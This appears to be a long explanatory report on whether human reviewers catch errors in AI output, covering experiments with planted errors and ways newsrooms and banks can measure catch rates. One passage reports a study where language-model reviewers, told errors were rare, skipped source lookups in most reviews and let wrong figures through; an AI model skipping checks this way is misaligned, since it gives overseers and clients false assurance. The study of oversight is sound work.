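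Journalists may know no more than readers do about whether their colleagues used AI. The journalist who made Dagbladet's quiz knew that colleagues had checked it, but not whether they had used AI to do so. If they had, the same tool may have helped write and approve the quiz.

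## Controlled experiments on whether people catch AI errors

In experiments, researchers can directly measure how often people catch AI errors, because they plant the errors and count how often people accept them. Most of these experiments use puzzles or medical cases. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given working editors or financial analysts AI summaries with planted errors and counted how many they caught.

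### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first. They studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

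Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer, chosen at random, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they opened it on only about half the questions. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, so they caught about 20% of its errors and wrongly rejected about 7% of its correct answers.

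The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were. People working alone got more than half the questions wrong, so many would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm, although it understates the effect on those who read the bad advice.

The chatbot also increased people's confidence, which averaged 77% with it and 65% without it. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each question, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A reviewer's confidence in a text may therefore be poor evidence of its accuracy.

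The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, accuracy was 33% with the time limit and 47% without it. The time limit had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice, but it made them less able to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Hurried participants did so in only 6% of the cases where they had consulted a faulty chatbot. When the chatbot was correct, hurried participants who used it often got 71% right, so a reliable chatbot was most useful to people under time pressure.

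### What payment and feedback changed

The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available, correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
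| Chatbot available, wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. They also made people slightly more likely to follow correct advice, so the improvement did not come from general suspicion of the chatbot.

But the harm from wrong advice did not shrink. People scored about 12 points lower with a faulty chatbot than with none when they got no payment or feedback, and about 19 points lower when they got both. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the increase could be chance. The incentives seem to have made people better at the puzzles generally without making them less reliant on the AI. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so it is unclear which one helped.

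People who trusted AI more followed its wrong advice more often, and those who did well on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

### Journalists, bankers and auditors

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), the closest study of journalists, had only two participants and no planted errors. The participants, both professional journalists, used AI to turn articles into scripts for short news videos. Nine of the 14 errors an editor would have wanted fixed came from the AI, and the journalists had missed them before filming. Most were faults of style or substance, such as empty dialogue or too few facts. When the editor asked whether "training railings" in one script was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The study counted only the errors the journalists missed, so the share of AI errors they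 caught is unknown.

In a task closer to an editor's ordinary work, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) paid experts to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference, where other experts accepted or rejected them. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports that editors who didn't know the source changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, partly because they found them more readable. The gap closed when editors were told the source, mainly because they then edited the human-written abstracts less. The AI-written abstracts may have needed fewer changes, since both kinds did about equally well with the reviewers. But if editors check readable text less closely, they may miss false sentences that are well written.

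The largest experiment with finance professionals was about discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 people who work in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. This is discouraging, but a wrong figure in a client note should be easier to catch than bias, which is a pattern across many applicants and is hard to see in one file.

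Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from AI alone with advice from a human and AI together. Their results went against the common worry that people will override good AI output. The field experiment measured how far customers followed the advice, so it doesn't show how many faulty recommendations a banker would stop.

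Two experiments, described by their designers for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), examined the opposite failure, in which auditors discount sound advice because it relied on AI. Every auditor received the same sound conclusion from a specialist, who was said to have relied on AI either heavily or less so. Auditors who had first thought about their weakest skills discounted the advice that relied heavily on AI, while those who had thought about their strongest skills did not. Asking auditors to think about their strengths is quick and cheap, but because the advice was always sound, the experiments don't show whether it would also make them accept more bad advice.

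### Doctors and planted errors

The best experiments with planted errors come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

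Experience therefore helped a great deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. This comparison is between good and bad advice, so part of the gap is the benefit of good advice. In a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice did push accuracy below its baseline.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group, or 14 points lower after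 statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with faulty recommendations, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course was not enough to protect them from AI errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

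### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In these experiments the AI was wrong between 30% and 50% of the time, far more often than a good newsroom tool. Research on visual search suggests that people would miss a larger share of the errors if the AI made fewer of them. When targets are rare, as weapons are in airport luggage, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

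*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants recruited online looked for a perfect letter T among lopsided, L-like shapes. A simulated model drew a box around whatever it identified as a T, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% between groups.

Some of the model's errors were easy to check. If it had boxed the wrong letter in a picture without a T, participants only had to look inside the box. They caught nearly all of these errors with the 50% model, but significantly fewer with the 95% model. If the model had missed a T, participants had to search the whole picture to find it. They did poorly on these errors at every level of model accuracy, and worse than people working without a model. Similarly, an editor can check a quotation more easily than notice a missing caveat.

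The evidence for the prevalence effect here is only suggestive. Each person using the 95% model saw just two easy errors. In a follow-up with 587 people, the catch rate again tended to fall as the model improved, but the trend was not statistically significant.

A better model can also improve the final result even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If the model makes half as many errors, fewer will get past the reviewer unless the reviewer's miss rate at least doubles, which is impossible if the reviewer already missed 60%. In the experiment, people's overall accuracy also rose as the model improved.

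Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may matter as much as the rate itself. Among people using the 50% model, those who overestimated its accuracy answered 67% of the faulty pictures correctly, compared with 85% for those who estimated it accurately. The cause could run in either direction, since someone who misses a model's errors will naturally think it makes few.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether reviewers check less when they are told that errors are rare, although its reviewers were apparently language models. The drafts had an error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Assuming that each wrong figure would take 600 minutes to correct, skipping checks saved 21 minutes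 per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of work later.

Human reviewers sometimes trust a good system too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified. A reviewer can waste time rechecking sound summaries and still miss most of the few bad ones.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

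People rely less on AI if they must commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). Answering first suits loan decisions and diagnoses, which have short answers. For a summary, it would mean writing one before seeing the AI's version. At Bergens Tidende, that would remove the entire time saving, and reporters would have good reason to resent it.

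A reviewer could instead note the main points and the most important caveat before opening the AI version. This might take a minute for a news story and longer for a company filing. It might also help the reviewer notice omissions. No experiment covered here has tested this shorter method.

### Explanations and easier verification

Explanations from an AI can increase over-reliance on it. Liu and Gao report that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. Otherwise, an explanation may only add persuasive text. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a faulty chatbot gave a reason for every wrong answer, and most people who read a wrong answer accepted it.

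In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how it worked. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but this benefit shrank greatly when the model's output was biased. Having the model reason at more length did not restore it.

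Easier verification looks more promising because it changes the work itself. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an output when it is harder to confirm independently. FinGround makes figures easier to check by linking them to the exact table cell. This may be the only remedy here that saves reviewers time. It does little to help them catch missing caveats, since there is no claim to link.

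### Warnings, signals and practice

Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence on whether they work is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made laypeople doing a simulated medical task less likely to pick up an AI's bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. An "always verify" notice in small print for advisers is probably weaker than either warning.

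A signal that flags doubtful cases can direct attention better than a general warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a score averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

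That is about half the loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors. The signal adds little to the doctor's workload but requires three more model runs per case. A green light beside a wrong recommendation could also make a doctor less careful, and the overall score doesn't show how often that happened.

Practice with known errors is appealing because the radiologists in Dratsch's study learned to trust the system from the opposite experience, a run of correct suggestions. The closest test of such practice is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but it combined instant feedback with payment. Feedback is also scarce in real review. For example, an editor who overlooks a missing caveat usually never hears about it. Planting known errors in the work would give reviewers some feedback and measure the share of errors they catch.

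### From puzzles to an accountable editor

Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that the puzzle experiments were a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild". Editors have advantages over the participants. They can usually check a name or figure against the source document, which requires no clever reasoning. They also know their subject, and experience reduced the radiologists' errors.

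The editor's task is harder in other ways. A puzzle is a few lines long and has one answer, while a filing can run to a hundred pages and the error may be something the summary left out. The editor also sees errors less often, and may be tired after a day of close reading, as staff at Scroll are. Because some of these differences make errors easier to catch and others make them harder, the 20% catch rate from the puzzles can't be used as an estimate for a newsroom or a bank.

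The effect of personal accountability is the largest unknown, and Shaw and Nave list it among the factors still to test. Losing a job or misleading a client matters far more than losing 20 cents. The doctors' results only partly fill this gap, because the doctors were professionals but no patient depended on their answers. Accountability doesn't always prevent errors. For example, the New York Times bureau chief who misquoted Poilievre was answerable for the article and had a link to the speech. To measure how often accountability prevents errors, an experiment would need to give editors their usual workload, plant a few errors in it, and put the editors' names on the result.

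## How an organisation can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes

A newspaper or bank could run much of that experiment itself, because it already has the reviewers, the workload and the names on the finished work. A checklist is cheaper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for high-risk AI in the EU. An inspector with a checklist asks whether reviewers have had training and know that they may trust the system too much. An inspector running a test counts the faulty outputs that reviewers detect over a set period of work. The checklist is quick, but an organisation can pass it with reviewers who catch very little. Tests take money and expertise, and a result from one kind of work may not apply to another.

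An organisation needs fewer resources if it only wants to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can plant errors, have two people check the same material, audit approved work or study how often reviewers change the AI's output. Each method can overstate how well reviewers perform.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone deliberately places in material under review. The organisation mixes the seeded outputs with ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 150 out of 200:

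catch rate = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%

A test with another 200 errors of the same kind would give a slightly different result by chance. The 95% interval, which shows how far chance could plausibly have shifted the figure, runs from about 69% to 81%.

The catch rate then goes into the formula for residual errors. If the AI writes 10,000 summaries a year and 4% of them are wrong, the number of faulty summaries that get out is:

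residual errors = 10,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.75) = 100

Allowing for the interval, the number could be anywhere from about 76 to 124. The organisation has to estimate the 4% separately, such as by carefully checking a random sample of drafts, because planted errors don't show how often the model makes its own.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose that 100 of the planted errors were wrong figures, of which the reviewers caught 95, and 100 were missing caveats, of which they caught 55. The overall rate is still 75%. But if three-quarters of the model's real errors are missing caveats, the reviewers catch only 65% of the real errors:

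(0.25 × 0.95) + (0.75 × 0.55) = 0.65

In that case 140 faulty summaries get out each year instead of 100. The organisation should either plant errors in the same proportions as the model makes them or weight the results afterwards, as here.

The result also depends on where in the process the errors are added. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws across all the work of their AI agents and report the share that neither automatic monitors nor people find. This measures the whole chain, including work that the monitors never checked. A newsroom like VG, where a model judge checks the text before a journalist does, could do the same, but it would learn little about the journalists. If the judge stopped 180 of 200 planted errors, only 20 would reach a person. To measure the journalists, the newsroom has to add the errors after the judge has finished.

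Planting errors makes errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of common errors than of rare ones. If a model gets one summary in 1,000 wrong, 10,000 summaries contain about ten real errors, and planting 200 more would make errors about 20 times as common. The measured catch rate would then probably be higher than the normal rate, because reviewers would be more alert than usual. If the organisation plants errors permanently, the measurement no longer has this distortion, because reviewers will always work with that extra alertness.

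### What airports have learned from fake threats

Airports have tested their baggage screeners like this for decades. Threat image projection software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described plans for the system in the United States. The software would record each screener's responses, and the Federal Aviation Administration would receive them every three months to judge how well security teams performed.

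A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the projection, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. A newsroom would likewise need to check an article again after removing a planted error, because the article may also contain a real one.

The best evidence on how far to trust the scores comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on the projections tended to do well on the covert tests, so the scores help to separate better screeners from worse ones.

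But screeners found real items in 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on projections should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats. A newspaper that planted errors could make the same mistake if it assumed that its editors catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones.

The airport's average score also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or just recognised images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%, because the test no longer separates good screeners from very good ones. A newsroom would likewise have to keep writing new errors for its test.

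Judging individuals takes far more data than judging a team. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. That is enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect someone's job, researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9, which took between 357 and 728 threats per screener. An editor who met two planted errors a week would need about a year to reach 100 and more than three years to reach 357.

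Regulators have started to recommend the method for people who supervise AI. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, described threat image projection as a way to keep them attentive. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes regularly planting anomalies and suggests reporting the error detection rate to management. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

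No newsroom or bank seems to have said publicly that it plants errors to test its reviewers, or to have published the share of errors they catch. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney advises companies to plant occasional errors in AI output and track who notices, but the article names no bank that does this. The Reuters Institute's article on AI governance doesn't mention such tests either. Morgan Stanley's published tests measure the model's performance, not how well advisers catch its mistakes. Some organisations may test their reviewers privately, but they have little reason to publish the results, since a catch rate of, say, 75% would sound worse than a rival's promise that an editor checks everything.

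### Having two people check the same material

An organisation can learn something from real errors by having two people check the same material without seeing each other's results. Suppose Anna finds 40 errors in a batch of summaries, Ben finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 50 different errors. Ben found 20 of Anna's 40, which is half. If he also finds half of all the errors, his 30 are half of the total:

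estimated errors = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

missed by both = 60 − 50 = 10

By this estimate, Anna caught 67% of the mistakes and Ben caught 50%. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The calculation assumes that Ben is as likely to find the errors Anna missed as the ones she caught. But an error that one person overlooks is often hard for everyone. Suppose a batch contains 30 wrong figures and 30 missing caveats, and Anna and Ben each have a 90% chance of catching a wrong figure and a 10% chance of catching a missing caveat. Each finds about 30 errors, about 25 are on both lists, and together they find about 35. The formula gives a total of 30 × 30 ÷ 25 = 36 errors, which would mean they missed one, when they actually missed about 25.

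All reviewers may miss the same error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the study had reported all its measures. Comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed these seven errors, which Litvak knew about only from having planted them.

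The estimate can also be too high, and having a third person confirm the findings helps prevent this. If six of the ten errors that only Ben reported turn out to be matters of taste, the estimate falls from 60 to 48.

The two reviews also have to be separate. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in parallel from a second reviewer who confirms or challenges the first reviewer's decision. Bergens Tidende uses the second arrangement. Its editor sees a short version that the reporter has already corrected, so nobody can count the errors that both would have found. For a sample of stories, the newspaper could also give the editor the uncorrected version.

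### Auditing approved work

In an audit, someone takes a random sample of approved items and checks each against its source. Suppose an auditor looks at 300 approved summaries and finds no errors. It would be tempting to conclude that almost nothing gets past the reviewers. But if 1% of approved summaries were wrong, about one random sample in 20 would still contain no errors. The organisation can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of items checked:

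upper limit = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

An error rate of 1% means 100 errors in 10,000 summaries, the same number that got past the reviewers in the example with planted errors. An audit that found no errors in 300 items would not rule out that rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 items and find no errors.

*Counting the Bandages* applies this rule to the question of when people can stop checking a model's drafts. In its main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that gets out takes 600. Checking is then worth the time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below that, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

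The auditor will also miss some errors. If the auditor catches 80% of them and finds none in a sample of 300, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.25%. Auditors therefore need more time than the original reviewers had, and should work from the source documents.

An audit of approved items measures only the errors that remain after review. To measure the catch rate, the auditor also has to check the drafts before review. If 12 of 300 drafts contain an error and three of those errors remain in the approved versions, the reviewers caught nine of 12, or 75%. With so few errors, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%. At an error rate of 4%, the auditor would have to read 5,000 drafts to find 200 real errors, so planting errors takes much less work. But using real errors avoids the question of whether planted ones are realistic. CNET's audit covered only published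 articles, so it could give only an upper limit on its editors' catch rate.

Audit records can also help explain errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies take random samples of AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed each item, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped with the review. They would also record how serious each defect was and how long it took to find. With the same records, a newspaper could tell whether an error was published because nobody reviewed the text or because a reviewer missed it.

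### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, is usually the easiest figure to collect because software can record it automatically. But like the share of summaries that staff fix in Bergen, it depends on both the model's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate, so a low override rate alone doesn't show whether the model makes few errors or reviewers miss many of them.

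The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have caught every error if VioGén was wrong in 5% of cases, but if it was wrong in 20%, they let at least three-quarters of its errors stand.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't really reviewing it. This comparison works only with enough data. If a model gets 4% of its outputs wrong, a careful reviewer has a 13% chance of seeing no errors in 50 outputs. In 200 outputs, the chance falls to about one in 3,500, so a reviewer who has approved all 200 has almost certainly let errors through. But if the model makes one error in 1,000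 outputs, the chance of seeing none in 200 is 82%, so a careful reviewer will usually approve all 200, as would someone who never reads them. The more accurate the model, the more an organisation needs to plant errors to distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve everything.

A change in how often reviewers override an AI can be more informative than the rate at any one time. Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* describes a hypothetical bank whose loan team overrides its AI much less often after 18 months because the analysts have gradually stopped using their own judgement on borderline cases. The model is no more accurate than before. An organisation that sees a similar decline without an improvement in its model has good reason to investigate, but the decline doesn't prove carelessness, since reviewers may have stopped making unnecessary changes.

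The ICO advises organisations to log the reason for each override, which lets them count factual corrections separately from changes of style. Without that distinction, an editor who rewrites headlines but misses wrong figures would appear thorough. Managers should also avoid setting a target for overrides, because reviewers could easily meet it with trivial edits.

### Separating skill from caution

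The catch rate has a similar weakness, because a reviewer who rejects every summary catches 100% of the errors. To judge a reviewer fairly, an organisation also needs the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags.

Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each summary makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that the reviewer flags it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Faulty summaries usually cause more suspicion than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The overlap is smaller for a skilled reviewer, while a cautious reviewer has a lower threshold and so flags more summaries of both kinds.

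If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the distance between the middles of the two curves measures skill. It is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes zero and lower percentages become negative. Suppose Carla catches 75% of errors and flags 10% of correct summaries, while David catches 90% of errors and flags 26% of correct summaries:

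Carla: d′ = 0.674 − (−1.282) = 1.96

David: d′ = 1.282 − (−0.643) = 1.92

The two reviewers are almost equally skilled, but David looks much better on catch rate alone because he is more cautious. The table shows what would happen if each of them checked the same 1,000 summaries, of which 40 are wrong.

| | Carla | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught, out of 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Correct summaries flagged, out of 960 | 96 | 250 |
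| Skill (d′) | 1.96 | 1.92 |

If an editor told Carla to be more careful, she would probably get results closer to David's. She would catch six more errors but also flag 154 more correct summaries, or about 26 for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile for articles about criminal allegations or notes about someone's pension, but not for clumsy headlines. To catch 90% of the errors without raising more false alarms, she would need more skill (a d′ of 2.56) or an easier way to check the summaries.

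Reviewers can catch most mistakes and still raise many false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 AI models that reviewed chip designs caught 94% of the real bugs but rejected about a fifth of the correct designs.

To measure false alarms, an organisation needs outputs that it knows to be correct. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the airport screeners' skill from their caution, because the system recorded only how many ordinary bags they rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as those on liquids. A newsroom's records have a similar gap, because an editor who changes a correct summary may just prefer different wording. The editor would have to mark which changes were meant to correct a fact.

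### Objections to planting errors

Strong evidence supports the objection that planted errors are too easy to spot. The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only nine of 504 planted in the same designs. A planted bug usually changed one visible symbol, whereas the real bugs were part of code that language models had generated to look right. AI-written summaries are also generated to look right, so human reviewers may well miss more of the real errors in them than the planted ones.

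The way people plant errors can make the results meaningless. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), the researchers first planted flaws in papers by inserting sentences that named the flaws. Their software searched for such phrases and found all of the flaws. The researchers then switched to deleting supporting evidence or rewriting passages without those phrases.

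Errors that a language model writes can also look out of place. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers. The readers found that 34% disrupted the flow between sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. An editor might notice the disruption without checking any facts. Airport baggage screening has the same problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats, and about a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

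A newsroom could test reviewers by planting mistakes that its model has made before. These are realistic, but probably easier to catch than average, because somebody caught them. It could also delete a caveat from a good summary, which is simple and leaves natural prose. Before the test, a colleague could try to tell the planted errors from real ones. An occasional audit of drafts and approved versions would show how much the planted errors inflate the catch rate.

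Staff may also resent the tests. Boston College describes research by Curtis Chan, who interviewed 89 employees and managers of the US Transportation Security Administration at a large airport. The agency had begun monitoring screeners after bags went missing, even though managers thought airline staff were more likely to blame. Screeners came to believe that managers were looking for any misbehaviour, such as checking a phone, and compared the monitoring to Big Brother. Reviewers might react similarly if managers planted errors in secret, although the research is about workplace surveillance rather than fake threats.

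Reviewers' resentment would be justified if managers punished them based on small samples. An editor who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 89%. The editor could easily be better than a colleague who caught 17. Coney suggests sharing anonymised results with the whole team, and the EDPS checklist asks organisations to look for the causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat. It also seems fair to tell staff that the programme exists, as the airport did with its screeners. Some reviewers may welcome the feedback.

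The most serious objection to planting errors is that one could be published. If reviewers catch 75% of 200 planted errors, they miss 50, and an organisation that relied on reviewers alone would publish those 50. The publishing software therefore has to hold back every item with a planted error, whatever the reviewer decides, and restore the correct text after the review. A bank would need the same safeguard before a note reached the client database.

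Even so, software can fail, and a newspaper that had deliberately planted an error like the "Russian" drones in Helsingin Sanomat would struggle to explain itself. Organisations could avoid planting errors in breaking news, in accusations against real people or in anything that triggers a payment. Tests that delay publication are also poorly suited to fast alerts like those from Reuters. The EDPS checklist limits planted anomalies to situations where they don't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance.

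Testing reviewers separately on old articles removes the risk that test errors will be published. But reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the result is better treated as their best catch rate than as their normal one.

### What to do when the catch rate is low

Comparing how reviewers do in a quiet test and on a normal shift can help explain a low catch rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and the EDPS checklist both recommend testing people's ability from time to time without the machine's help. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted errors in a quiet test but only 60% during a normal shift. They know how to find the errors, so the likely problem is time or attention. If they catch 60% in both, they may lack knowledge of the subject, or the errors may be too hard to detect from the material they have.

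When reviewers lack time, the obvious remedy is to give each of them less work. The EDPS checklist suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews. Changing what reviewers check may also help. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. A newsroom whose editors catch most wrong figures but few missing caveats could use software to check the figures and have editors concentrate on the caveats. It would then have to measure the catch rate again, because the software will also miss some wrong figures.

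When reviewers miss mistakes because they lack skill, training can focus on what they miss. Under EU rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass an image test before they resume screening. Editors could go through the errors they missed, with the source beside each one. Telling them only that they scored 60% would probably make them more suspicious of everything, which would raise false alarms as well as the catch rate.

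Making errors easier to find may help more than buying a better AI. In the mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages*, well-informed reviewers check less as the AI improves, so about the same share of drafts goes out with an error until the AI is good enough to need no checking. That share is 0.85% in the paper's main example, and it halves to about 0.42% if links to the source cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half. Real reviewers won't follow the formula exactly, since it assumes they know the error rate and weigh the consequences of every mistake.

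An organisation should decide in advance how many errors it will accept. Suppose a bank will tolerate 50 faulty notes in 10,000. If 4% of the notes the AI drafts are wrong, reviewers have to catch 87.5% of them. If reviewers can catch only 75%, the bank has to halve the AI's error rate to 2% or use the AI for less. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as a partly or fully manual process, while developers fix the system. The EDPS goes further and says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until its makers have fixed it.

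A bank would do better to measure the catch rate before it gives each adviser more clients. Once each adviser has three times as many, going back to manual work would be much harder than at Bergens Tidende, where the short versions take little time to write by hand.
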